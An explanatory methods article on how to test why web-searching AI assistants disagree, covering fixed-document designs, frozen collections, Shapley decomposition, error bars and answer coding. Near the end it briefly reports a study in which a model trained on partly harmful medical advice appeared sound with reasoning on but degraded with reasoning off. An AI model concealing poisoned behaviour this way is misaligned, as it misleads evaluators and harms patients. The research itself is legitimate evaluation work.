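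A new set of 335 questions supports the idea that memory raises search scores. Each question depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the researchers built the set. No model got more than 2 percent right without search, and scores with search were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed about the same effort on both sets, so the new questions probably aren't much harder to research.

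These scores are lower than those in the news audit, where assistants with search answered around 90 percent of questions about recent events correctly, but *LiveBrowseComp* was a harder test. It left out prominent events and required several steps of searching, whereas the audit offered five options and often asked about widely reported stories. An assistant may therefore answer reliably about a major flood but poorly about a minor local one.

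For the mariner question, all this means that a citation can be accurate without being the reason for the answer. A tester who compares two assistants can ask each one the question several times with search and several times without. The combinations suggest different causes:

| With search | Without search | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The assistants disagree | They agree | The disagreement arises through search, including how each model uses it |
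| They disagree | They disagree in the same way | The models could produce the disagreement without search |
| They disagree | One or both say they don't know | The models' stored knowledge doesn't explain the disagreement |
| They agree | They disagree | Search brings the answers together |

The second result doesn't entirely rule out search as a cause. GPT-5 might have learned the ten percent figure in training and also find only pages that give ten percent, in which case either source would have been enough to produce the answer.

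### What search-off results can tell users

OpenAI's test of political bias, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), excluded behaviour tied to web search because search involves separate systems for retrieving and selecting sources. The test has about 500 questions in US English, with five political slants on each of 100 topics. The model GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five kinds of bias, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier models.

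Only some of the five measures concern how a model treats facts. Two of them, one-sided coverage and unjustified refusal to discuss politics, cover what a model omits or refuses. The other three cover whether it dismisses the user's view, amplifies the user's slant or presents political opinions as its own. A good score therefore doesn't mean that the model gets disputed figures right.

Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* objects that answers based on search make up a significant part of how GPT-5 works. This is a fair criticism of any claim about the whole product. OpenAI also estimates from a sample of real use that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but it doesn't say whether the sample included answers that used search. If it didn't, the estimate can't cover the bias that a one-sided set of sources might introduce.

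The objection has less force when a test is meant to explain a disagreement rather than to reproduce what most users see. The tester then needs to know what the model would say without any pages, and can't learn that while search is on. It is a mistake to use results from a test designed for one of these purposes as if they served the other.

The same distinction matters for official evaluations of Chinese models, such as those by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Results from running the downloaded weights without tools describe the model, while results from the developer's own service may also reflect the service's filters and, if it was available, search. A reader needs to know how the model was run and whether it could search before using a government finding to explain what a chatbot told someone.

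A model may also behave differently when it has pages to work from, and running the weights locally doesn't solve this problem. R1, for example, summarized articles on subjects it otherwise avoided. An assistant that refuses a question with search off might therefore answer it with search on, so a tester also needs to check how the model responds when given the pages.

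## Giving every model the same documents

In the fixed-document condition, every model receives the same saved documents and cannot search. If GPT-5 and a second model read the same ten reports on the flood and still give different numbers, the search engine can't be the cause. If their answers now agree, the original disagreement probably came from reading different pages.

### Preparing the documents

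A tester who has asked the flood question from Rabat and Toronto, or with two search tools, saves the text of the pages that each search returned, along with the outlet and date. The pages from each place or search tool form one set, and every model answers from every set. This is called a crossed design. If both models answer 180,000 from the Rabat pages and 50,000 from the Toronto pages, the pages explain the difference between the cities. The tester can later use the same answers to calculate how much of a disagreement comes from search.

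Real search results often differ in several ways at once, so the tester also puts together some simpler sets:

| Documents | What the answers show |
|---|---|
| Every count in the pages is 180,000 | Whether the model reports the number in front of it |
| Half the pages give 50,000 and half give 180,000 | Which number it prefers, and whether it mentions the conflict |
| The pages describe the flood but give no count | Whether it declines to answer or supplies a number of its own |

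A model that answers 180,000 when no page gives a count must have guessed the number or learned it in training, so its correct answers from the first set are weak evidence that it used the pages. A stricter check is to change the number in the saved pages to an invented one, such as 140,000, because a model is very unlikely to give that number unless it used the pages.

The order of the documents and the repetition of claims can also affect the answer, even if the facts stay the same. A model may favour an option for its position alone, so Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, showed models every pair of conflicting records in both orders. They found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could make models prefer it. Three websites that reprinted one agency's early count might therefore outweigh a single later report. To control for both effects, the tester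 should include the same number of pages for each figure and run each set in at least two orders.

Some models can take in less text than others, so the tester should cut the pages to a similar length and check that the sentence with the number is still there. Language also matters, because *XRAG* (2025) found that the five models it tested had trouble reasoning over documents in several languages. Translating every page into one language removes that difficulty, but the original mix is closer to what an assistant reads.

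The tester then leaves the search tool out of the API request, puts the documents before the question and starts a new conversation each time. Each combination needs at least two runs to measure repeat-run noise. The instructions should tell the model whether it may use its own knowledge. Restricting it to the documents tests how it reads them, while letting it use its own knowledge as well is closer to how an assistant normally works.

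### A test with 251 disputed territories

The most thorough published example is BordIRlines, a collection of questions and documents about disputed territories. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) used it in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* to ask models which country each of 251 territories belongs to. They asked about each territory in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it, for a total of 720 questions in 49 languages. For Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast that Morocco also claims, the questions were in English, Spanish and Arabic.

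Each question came with ten passages from Wikipedia. A search system picked them from articles about the territory and its claimants, and the researchers varied which languages it could use:

| Choice of documents | Passages for the Spanish question about Ceuta |
|---|---|
| Language of the question | Spanish |
| Language of the question and English | Spanish and English |
| English only | English |
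| All relevant languages | Spanish, English and Arabic |
| Swapped | Arabic |

Every model received the same passages for a given question and choice of documents, so differences between the models can't come from the search. The models had instructions to consider both the passages and their prior knowledge. They had to name one of the claimants and could not answer "none".

The study's three measures all start from a score that is 100 if two answers name the same country and 0 if they don't. Factuality compares the answer to the English question with Wikipedia's answer. Consistency is the average score over all pairs of answers about the same territory in different languages. If a model's answer for Ceuta is Spain in English and Spanish but Morocco in Arabic, only one of the three pairs agrees, so its consistency is 33.

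Geopolitical bias measures whether a model agrees with Wikipedia more often in the language of the country that controls the territory than in the languages of the other claimants:

bias = (agreement in the controlling country's language − agreement in the other languages) ÷ agreement in the other languages

Without documents, GPT-4o agreed with Wikipedia on 77.4 percent of territories when asked in the controlling country's language and 67.7 percent when asked in the other languages. Its bias was therefore (77.4 − 67.7) ÷ 67.7, or 14.3 percent.

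These are the results for the four models that the study discusses most:

| Model | Consistency: no documents | Question's language | All relevant languages | Bias: no documents | Question's language | All relevant languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 76.9 | 85.2 | 14.3% | 12.4% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.6 | 72.9 | 77.9 | 21.3% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.6 | 70.9 | 74.3 | 25.4% | 24.5% | 13.0% |
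| Command-R | 66.4 | 75.2 | 83.6 | 31.2% | 12.9% | 6.1% |

The paper's main text gives somewhat different averages over ten runs. Consistency for Cohere's Command-R model rose from 64.2 without documents to 74.3 with documents in the question's language and 78.7 with documents in all relevant languages. GPT-4o fell from 79.9 without documents to 77.2 with documents in the question's language. Each change is in the same direction in both sets of figures.

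Documents in the question's language therefore made one model more consistent and another less so. Li, Luo and colleagues note that Cohere trained Command-R specifically to answer from documents, which may be why it changed the most. GPT-4o was already fairly consistent, and giving it Spanish passages for one question and Arabic passages for another probably made its answers differ more. Documents in all the relevant languages reduced bias in all four models.

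Consistency alone doesn't make a model reliable. The highest consistency score in the study, 93.5, came from Llama 3 1B, a very small model, when it had no documents. But it agreed with Wikipedia on only 42.9 percent of territories, about what random guessing would achieve. It may have favoured one answer option whatever the question.

Documents in the question's language raised factuality scores from 77.0 to 81.4 for GPT-4o and from 68.9 to 75.2 for Llama 3 8B. Some of that gain was to be expected, because the documents and the answer key both came from Wikipedia. Wikipedia may also be wrong about a disputed territory, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate answer.

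The results with swapped documents are better evidence that models follow what they read. When questions came with passages in a different language, such as a Spanish question with Arabic passages, the bias turned negative for GPT-4o mini (−4.5 percent), Llama 3 8B (−9.0 percent) and Command-R (−0.8 percent). These models agreed with Wikipedia slightly less often in the controlling country's language than in the others. GPT-4o's bias fell to 4.7 percent but stayed positive.

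In one case, two models drew different conclusions from the same passages. China and North Korea have disputed islands in the Yalu River, which forms their border. Without documents, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both said the islands belonged to China. The search then supplied passages that were mostly irrelevant, and the relevant ones were neutral. GPT-4o kept its answer, but GPT-4o mini switched to North Korea for the English questions, and for the Chinese ones when the passages were in English. Both models received the same passages and were made by OpenAI, so the difference can't be due to the search engine or the developer.

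The language of the question can have a similar effect. GPT-4o received the same neutral English passage each time it was asked, in several languages, about the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. In answers that cited documents, it chose Vietnam when the question was in Vietnamese and China when it was in simplified Chinese. A tester who gives two models the same pages but asks in different languages could therefore mistake an effect of language for a difference in disposition.

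### Replacing Wikipedia with state media

Wikipedia tries to keep its articles neutral, but a browsing assistant also reads pages from outlets that promote a government's view. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) repeated the 720 questions with articles from state media. They used articles in English, which are mainly for foreign readers, and articles in local languages, and they tried two ways of choosing them. For a question in Russian about Crimea, one method supplied only articles from Russian outlets, and the other drew on the state media of every claimant.

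Wikipedia raised factuality in seven of eight comparisons and left it about the same in the other. State media lowered it in eight of 16 comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in six. Part of this contrast arises because answers were still scored against Wikipedia. But if a model's answers can move away from Wikipedia when its sources do, a test that supplies only Wikipedia will probably make assistants look more reliable than they are on the open web.

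Models showed the largest bias when they read only one country's English-language articles. The bias exceeded 100 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, meaning they agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often in the controlling country's language as in the others. The researchers could not tell whether the English articles were more slanted or the models followed English text more readily. A tester could separate these explanations by translating the same articles and comparing the answers.

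Mixing the claimants' articles made every model more consistent and less biased than supplying one country's articles, but it also produced the lowest factuality. A balanced set of sources can therefore make answers in different languages more alike without making them more accurate.

The study also links these results to publishers blocking AI companies. Among state media pages in a large collection of English web text, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The researchers attribute the last part of the rise to independent broadcasters opting out of crawlers. However, state media make up well under one percent of all the pages, and the collection isn't any particular assistant's index.

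The researchers used the same four 2024 models as in the Wikipedia test to keep the results comparable. They leave open whether newer models behave the same way.

### Newer models and conflicting reports

In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 from December 2025, on a problem much like the flood question. They inserted two contradictory sentences into a collection of up to 34 news articles. In one example, the original singer of an invented band was John Delcroft in one article and John Ashwren in another, and the models had to name the singer.

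The models almost never mentioned the conflict. Each model answered 2,400 such questions from about 1,000 words of text and another 2,400 from about 25,000 words. GPT-5.2 gave both names in none of the short cases and 13 of the long ones, and no model did so more than 23 times in 2,400. The question included an instruction to give only the full name, which discouraged any mention of a conflict. Removing that instruction helped, but the models still didn't mention the large majority of conflicts. The reasoning models ran at their lowest effort setting, so they might do better in ordinary use.

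A model's confident answer is no sign that its sources agreed. If GPT-5 read one report of 50,000 evacuees and another of 180,000, it could easily give one number without mentioning the other.

To test whether language affected the choice, the researchers made a second version of each collection, swapping the languages of the two contradictory sentences and the articles around them. The names and their positions stayed the same, so a model that picked the Chinese sentence both times was following the language. Most models tended not to choose Russian, and several favoured Chinese. Models also tended to favour the language of the question. GPT-5 mini, for instance, followed English over another language in 221 of 480 comparisons and Russian in only 38 of 480.

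Chinese and Western models had broadly similar preferences, although the Chinese models' preferences were somewhat stronger, and only the Chinese models showed a slight bias against English. This is a reason not to assume that a disagreement between an American assistant and a Chinese one reflects where the companies are based. A tester can use the same swap for the flood by giving the models the 50,000 report in English and the 180,000 report in Arabic, then reversing the languages.

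Schuster and colleagues examined whether models trust some sources more than others. They gave 13 downloadable models two records about an invented person, place or organization that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They first asked without naming any sources, then attributed each record to an invented source, and measured the change:

source preference = probability of an answer with sources named − its probability without them

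If naming a government agency as the source raises an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.7, the preference is 0.2. The models mostly ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to either individuals or social media users.

The models differed far more in whether they would answer at all. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered" and named no sources, the average probability of choosing it ranged from 0.2 percent for two of the OLMo 2 models to 59.4 percent for Qwen2.5 32B. Size mattered even within one company's range, since the smallest Qwen model tested averaged only 2.0 percent. Declining would have been sensible, because nothing in the records could settle the question. Given the same two flood reports, one model might choose a number and another might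 decline, and a tester who recorded only the numbers would miss this difference, the clearest one between the models.

### Shuffling and altering search results

A model can't answer questions about invented facts from memory, but people usually ask assistants about things already covered in their training data. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered real search results to see how much GPT-4o relied on them. They gave the model excerpts from web pages and asked for ranked lists, such as the best SUVs or the top family law firms in Toronto. They then changed the excerpts and measured how many places each name moved on average.

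| Change | Well-known names | Lesser-known names |
|---|---|---|
| Excerpts in random order | 2.30 | 4.15 |
| Random order, model told to use only the excerpts | 1.52 | 0.46 |
| Two names swapped throughout the excerpts | 2.60 | 4.63 |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o relied mainly on memory for well-known names and on the excerpts for lesser-known ones. The results from swapping names are weaker support for this than they seem. If GPT-4o had simply followed the altered text, the two names would have traded places and the rest would have stayed put. Even if the first and last names on a list of *n* trade places, the average movement is

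2 × (n − 1) ÷ n

which is always less than two places. Both measured averages were higher, and random order alone moved the lists almost as far. Much of the movement was therefore probably general instability, and the paper gives no figure for repeating the unaltered request.

The names in the rankings are better evidence of memory, since on average 16 percent of them appeared in none of the excerpts. In the questions about SUVs, this happened in 3 percent of cases for Honda and 73 percent for Infiniti. So an answer with citations can contain items that no retrieved excerpt mentions. The instruction to use only the excerpts also greatly reduced the effect of order for lesser-known names, so a tester who wants stable answers about obscure subjects should probably include it.

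In *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, Smirnov (2026) repeatedly gave models the same seven to ten shopping results for each of 90 queries and asked them to cite the three most relevant. The seven runs per query varied the order of the results, their web addresses, the instructions, the randomness of the output or the model. For 48 of the queries, at least one of the results was among the three cited in all seven runs.

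If the models had chosen at random from seven results, the chance that a particular result would appear in all seven runs would be

(3 ÷ 7)⁷ ≈ 0.0027

With seven results per query, this would happen for fewer than two of the 90 queries. The models clearly had stable preferences, and they generally shared them. But they were all small OpenAI models, so this doesn't show whether Claude and Gemini would choose the same pages.

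Stable preferences are also not necessarily a bias, as Smirnov, who works for an AI company, argues. In his example about Starbucks gift cards, the models cited Best Buy and an Amazon listing every time and Starbucks's own page only twice. The excerpt from the Starbucks page was mostly stray text about a slideshow, so it was reasonable to prefer the shops.

### Letting every model search the same collection

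A fair objection is that supplying the documents removes both the search engine and each model's own habits in writing queries and choosing results, such as searching in English.

A frozen collection, a large set of saved pages that every model searches with the same tool, partly addresses the objection. The pages don't change, and no publisher or location setting can affect what any one model retrieves, but each model still writes its own queries.

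Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a collection, *BrowseComp-Plus*, from BrowseComp, a set of questions that require long web searches. They had OpenAI's o3 look for pages that supported the known answers, and student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking them. To make the search difficult, the researchers added pages that came up in searches for parts of a question but didn't answer it. The collection has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, averaging about six supporting documents per question.

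Because they knew which documents supported each answer, they could compare a model that received the evidence with the same model searching for it:

| Model | Correct when given the evidence | Correct when searching the collection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.5% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.3% | 10.4% |

When given the evidence, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B were about ten points apart, and up to six of those points were because the documents were too long for Qwen3-32B. When they had to search, the gap was 25 points. Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than one search per question, and GPT-4.1 averaged almost nine. Two models can therefore read almost equally well but search very differently, and a fixed-document test would miss most of the difference. The objection is serious for difficult questions, but it probably matters less for a widely reported event, where a single search may find the answer.

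A model's accuracy can also depend on how much of each document it reads. The search tool returned five documents at a time and showed only the opening of each. When the researchers let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4 to 43.6 percent. A tester should therefore give every model the same way to open full documents.

A frozen collection still replaces the company's search engine with the tester's, so it can't reproduce what ChatGPT or Gemini would have found on the web. When building their collection, Chen, Ma and colleagues also dropped questions for which o3 gave no usable evidence, which could favour models that search as o3 does.

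Later projects have made frozen collections larger and varied how models explore them. *CORE* (2026) uses one collection of 6.1 million Wikipedia articles and another of 553 million web documents. *AgentWebBench* (2026) uses English pages from a 2022 copy of the web and gives each website its own search. A tester could adapt this setup to block one publisher and see whether the answers change. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), models look through the BrowseComp-Plus documents with ordinary file commands instead of a search index, so no page goes unread because a search engine ranked it too low.

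Two studies that use the same frozen pages may still not be comparable. Xiong and Zhang (2026) note in *SimpleWikiSearch* that scores also depend on how a study cleans and divides the text, which search method it uses and how it presents the results. A study should keep these details the same for every model and report them. Saving the pages early also helps. *UniACE* (2026) had to use Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 to find replacements for BrowseComp pages that had disappeared from the web.

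These collections test whether a model can find one well-supported answer, not what it does when regions report different facts. For the flood, the tester can build a small collection from all the pages returned by the searches in Rabat and Toronto, the reports those searches missed, and some pages about other floods. Both models then search it for the number of evacuees. If they agree when given the same documents but disagree when they search the collection, the difference comes from how they search. The query logs may show, for example, that one model never searched in Arabic.

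## Calculating how much of a disagreement comes from search

A tester can use the answers from a crossed design to calculate how much of a disagreement comes from the pages and how much from the models.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Assistants A and B disagree on many of 200 questions. For each question, the tester picks one claim to look for, such as that the authorities evacuated around 180,000 people. The tester saves the pages that A's search returned (documents a) and the pages that B's search returned (documents b), turns search off, and has both models answer every question from each set. These are the shares of answers that assert the claim:

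| | Documents a | Documents b |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The original disagreement is between model A with documents a (0.80) and model B with documents b (0.20), a gap of 0.60. To get from one to the other, the tester has to change both the documents and the model, in either order.

If the documents change first, model A's share falls from 0.80 to 0.50, so the documents account for 0.30. Replacing model A with model B then lowers the share to 0.20, so the model accounts for the other 0.30. If the model changes first, the share falls from 0.80 to 0.60, and changing the documents then lowers it to 0.20, so the model accounts for 0.20 and the documents for 0.40.

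| Order | Due to documents | Due to model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents first | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model first | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average of both | 0.35 | 0.25 |

A tester who tried only one order could report that the pages explain half of the gap, or two-thirds of it, from the same answers. Neither order is more correct than the other, so the usual solution is to average them:

documents' contribution = ½ × [(A with a − A with b) + (B with a − B with b)]

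model's contribution = ½ × [(A with a − B with a) + (A with b − B with b)]

The documents then account for 58 percent of the gap and the model for 42 percent.

Economists call this a Shapley decomposition, after a rule in game theory that divides a payoff among players by averaging what each one adds over every order in which they could join. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) developed it for the study of inequality. According to *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025), it is the only method in which the contributions add up to the total, the order doesn't matter, a factor that never changes the outcome gets zero, and the contributions scale with the outcome. With two factors, it gives the same result as the "main effects" in an ordinary two-by-two experiment. *Don't Regenerate, Debug*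 (2026) uses the two-factor formulas to compare two models and two methods of repairing programs for AI chips.

The documents' contribution includes the effect of the queries as well as the search engine, because each model wrote the queries that led to its pages. If the tester can attach search tools to both models, they can treat the queries as a third factor. The tester then needs eight combinations of queries, search engine and answering model, and averages over the six orders in which the factors can be changed. Each further factor doubles the number of combinations, so it makes sense to group factors that change together.

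Percentages can also mislead when the two causes work in opposite directions. Suppose the documents raise the gap by 0.30 and the model lowers it by 0.20, leaving 0.10. The documents would then account for "300 percent" of the disagreement. Audoly and colleagues give a similar warning about negative contributions. Reporting the contributions themselves, here 0.30 and −0.20, is safer.

### What the interaction means

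The two orders give different results because the documents affect one model more than the other. The interaction measures this difference:

interaction = (B with a − B with b) − (A with a − A with b) = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10

Changing the documents moves model B's answers by 0.40 and model A's by only 0.30. This 0.10 difference is the interaction. If it were zero, the split between search and model would be the same whether the documents or the model were changed first. Model A may rely more on what it learned in training, or the two models may handle conflicting pages differently. The interaction alone isn't enough to tell which.

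Statisticians disagree about whether to report the interaction separately. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) argues that they should, because the interaction is a joint effect that belongs to neither factor. It compares the interaction to the pleasure of drinking instant coffee, which requires both powder and water and can't sensibly be credited to whichever was added last. The US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual on explaining differences between two rates, prefers to leave the interaction out because this makes the results easier to interpret.

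Reporting the joint term separately still leaves the choice of starting point arbitrary. Starting from model A with documents a, changing only the documents lowers the share by 0.30, and changing only the model lowers it by 0.20. Changing both lowers it by 0.60, so the joint term accounts for the remaining 0.10. Starting from model B with documents b, the separate changes raise the share by 0.40 and 0.30. Together they exceed the full difference of 0.60 by 0.10, so the joint term is now negative. The simplest remedy is to publish the shares for all four combinations of model and documents, so that readers can calculate any of these versions.

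A large interaction can reverse a conclusion. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026), Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues studied a related method, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups comes from their characteristics. Among intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 points higher than women's. With women as the reference group, the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to the gap. With men as the reference group, it reduced the gap by 0.7 points, though this was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

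At least one component changed sign in 27 of the 139 patient subsets they analysed with ordinary linear regression, but only two of those reversals were significant at the 5 percent level. They recommend always reporting both directions and warn that averaging the two results hides the problem when their signs differ. For example, if model B's shares had been 0.30 with documents a and 0.40 with documents b, the documents' effect would be 0.30 for model A and −0.10 for model B, and the average of 0.10 would be wrong for both.

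A chatbot tester can give model A the other assistant's pages and see what it answers, whereas the hospital researchers had to use a statistical model to estimate how one group would have fared with the other's characteristics.

### Adding the search-off results

The search-off condition adds a third column to the table. In the invented cases below, all the pages in documents a support the claim, while those in documents b conflict.

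| Pattern | Model | Search off | Documents a | Documents b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree without search, differ with it | A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| | B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Differ in every condition | A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| | B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Differ only on conflicting documents | A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| | B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

In all three cases, when each model is given the pages its own assistant retrieved, model A asserts the claim in 90% of its answers and model B in 30%. Someone who only compared the two assistants side by side would see the same gap of 60 percentage points each time.

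When the models agree without search and disagree only when given different pages, the pages account for the whole 0.60. This is the clearest evidence that search caused a disagreement. But if the questions concern events after the models' training, both models may have been guessing when they agreed without search.

When the models differ in every condition, the model accounts for 0.50 of the gap and the documents for 0.10. New pages change each model's answers by the same amount, but the answers are far apart to begin with. The models may have learned different facts or have different dispositions.

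When the models differ only on conflicting documents, the formula gives 0.40 to the documents and 0.20 to the model, with an interaction of 0.40. The average is a poor summary here because the models behave identically until the pages disagree. Then one might follow the latest report while the other follows the figure that appears most often. The tester can check this by going back to the simpler sets in which half the pages give each number.

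In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared similar conditions on real claims. They asked 15 models to rate more than 6,000 statements that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Some models answered from memory, some could search the web, and all were also tested with summaries of PolitiFact articles provided. Web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's articles were online.

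The summaries helped much more, but how much depended on the model. On a score from 0 to 1 that weights the six ratings equally, they added 0.26 for the small model Llama 3.2 3B and 0.66 for GPT-4o mini. This difference is an interaction between model and documents. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could score well by copying it. The gains therefore show more about whether models find and follow a stated answer than about how well they weigh evidence.

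### Repeat runs and confidence intervals

The shares in the worked example would all change somewhat if the tester ran the 200 questions again or wrote 200 others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates these two sources of error. Asking each question several times and averaging the answers reduces the error from variation between runs, but only adding questions can reduce the error from the choice of questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, notes that one model's results can differ between two tests by more than the published gap between two models.

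A rough calculation shows how precise the example is. With one answer per question, the variance of each share *p* is *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ 200. Treating the four shares as independent gives these intervals:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Documents' contribution | 0.35 | 0.29 to 0.41 |
| Model's contribution | 0.25 | 0.19 to 0.31 |
| Documents' contribution minus model's | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.20 |
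| Interaction | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.22 |

So 200 questions are enough to show that both the documents and the model matter, but barely enough to show that the documents matter more. That comparison depends only on the two mixed cases, because the difference between the contributions equals the share for B with a minus the share for A with b. The interaction between the documents and the model could easily be zero.

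The true intervals are probably narrower, because both models answered the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. A paired analysis uses this by calculating the difference on each question before averaging. Wang gives the example of a test with 164 questions and a model that gets half of them right. The smallest difference that an unpaired comparison of single answers can detect is about 11 points, while pairing and averaging over repeats reduce this to between 2 and 4.

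To plan the number of questions, a tester can use the formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, it is approximately

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ²_A ÷ K + σ²_B ÷ K) ÷ δ²

Here *n* is the number of questions, *K* is the number of answers to each, and δ is the difference to detect. The term ω² measures how much the true difference varies between questions, and the σ² terms measure how much each model's results vary when the same question is repeated. With Miller's illustrative values (ω² = 1/9 and both σ² = 1/6), detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 350 questions with one answer each, 220 with two answers or 115 with ten.

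With a fixed number of answers, the tester therefore gains more by asking more questions than by repeating each one more often, although measuring the noise takes at least two answers per question. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's wording varies, because this can change the answers themselves.

The tester can calculate the final intervals with a bootstrap, as Chen and Koudas did for the localization index, by repeatedly resampling the questions and recalculating the contributions each time. Each resample must keep all the answers to a question together, including answers to its translations and paraphrases. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, resampled whole questions because six paraphrases of one question are not six independent tests. On one reading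 test, Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error.

Resampling works less well for small sets. If a model asserts the claim in all 20 of its answers, every resample gives 100 percent and the interval has no width. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that both standard and resampled intervals were too narrow with 100 questions or fewer. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that still gives a range when every answer is the same. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84 to 100 percent.

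Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model. In the crossed design, the tester can replace model B's answers with a second set from model A. The model's contribution should then be close to zero, and a clearly larger figure would suggest a fault in the procedure.

### Disagreements that cancel out

Two models can assert a claim equally often overall and still disagree on every question. If model A asserts it only on the first 100 of 200 questions and model B only on the other 100, both have a share of 0.50 and the gap is zero. The effects of documents can cancel out in the same way when they push answers in one direction on some questions and the opposite direction on others.

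Kaplan ran into a version of this problem in a preliminary test of how further training had changed a model's behaviour. The overall score across seven kinds of behaviour stayed the same, although two of the seven had clearly shifted.

Disagreement on individual questions can't cancel out in this way. Suppose that, on one question with fixed documents, model A asserts the claim with probability *p*_A and model B with probability *p*_B. The chance that their answers differ, minus the average chance that two answers from the same model differ, is

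excess disagreement = (*p*_A − *p*_B)²

If model A asserts the claim 90 percent of the time and model B 10 percent, their answers differ 82 percent of the time. Two answers from the same model differ 18 percent of the time, so the excess is 64 percentage points. If the models swap roles on half of the questions, the average gap between their rates is zero, but the excess is still 64 points. A tester should report the excess next to the contributions and list the questions where it is largest, since reading those answers often reveals the cause.

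### Coding answers claim by claim

All these calculations depend on what counts as asserting a claim. Before reading any answers, the tester should write each claim as one sentence that includes its date, unit and place. For the flood, the sentence might be "The authorities evacuated around 180,000 residents of Ksar el-Kebir in total during the floods of late January 2026." If an answer also gives the share of the city's population, the tester codes that as a separate claim.

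| What the answer contains | Code |
|---|---|
| "Around 180,000 people" | Asserts |
| "Approximately 50,000 people" | Contradicts |
| "Reports range from 50,000 to 180,000" | Gives both |
| An account of the flood without a number | Omits |
| "I couldn't find a reliable figure" | Doesn't know |
| "I can't discuss this topic" | Refuses |

Refusals need their own count because they can change the result. Suppose that, of model B's 200 answers from documents b, 40 assert the claim, 60 contradict it and 100 are refusals. The share that assert it is 0.20 of all the answers but 0.40 of those that aren't refusals. If model A never refuses, leaving out refusals reduces the original gap from 0.60 to 0.40. The 0.60 gap is the difference in how often users would see the claim, and the 0.40 gap is the difference in how often the models assert it when they don't refuse.

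Published studies treat such answers differently. DeVerna and colleagues let models choose "Not Enough Information", left those answers out of the main score and analysed them separately. Kaplan counted hedged answers as failures. Either choice can be reasonable, but readers can compare the results only if each study publishes how many answers received each code. The tester can also apply the decomposition to refusals alone. If model B refuses equally often with both sets of documents and model A never refuses with either, the difference in refusals comes entirely from the model.

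Two people should independently code a sample of the answers without knowing which model or documents produced them. A language model can code the rest if its coding is checked. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases largely cancel out when it rates the same model before and after a change. That argument is weaker for two different models, because the judge may score one model's style of hedging more favorably than the other's.

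### Keeping a record of the test

A repeatable test needs a record of every request, including those that failed:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Date and time | Both the news and the model can change |
| Exact model version, and whether the tester used the app or the API | A model can change under the same name |
| Declared location and network location | Assistants may use either one |
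| Language and full wording of the question and instructions | Each can change the search or the answer |
| The model's search queries | They help to separate the model's part in the search from the engine's |
| Full list of results, in order | Citations leave out pages the model saw |
| Saved text of every page | Publishers edit and remove pages |
| Settings for search, reasoning, temperature and page length | Each can change the answer |
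| Every answer and its codes | Others can check the coding and recalculate the shares |

The reasoning setting is easy to overlook. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Two testers using different settings could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

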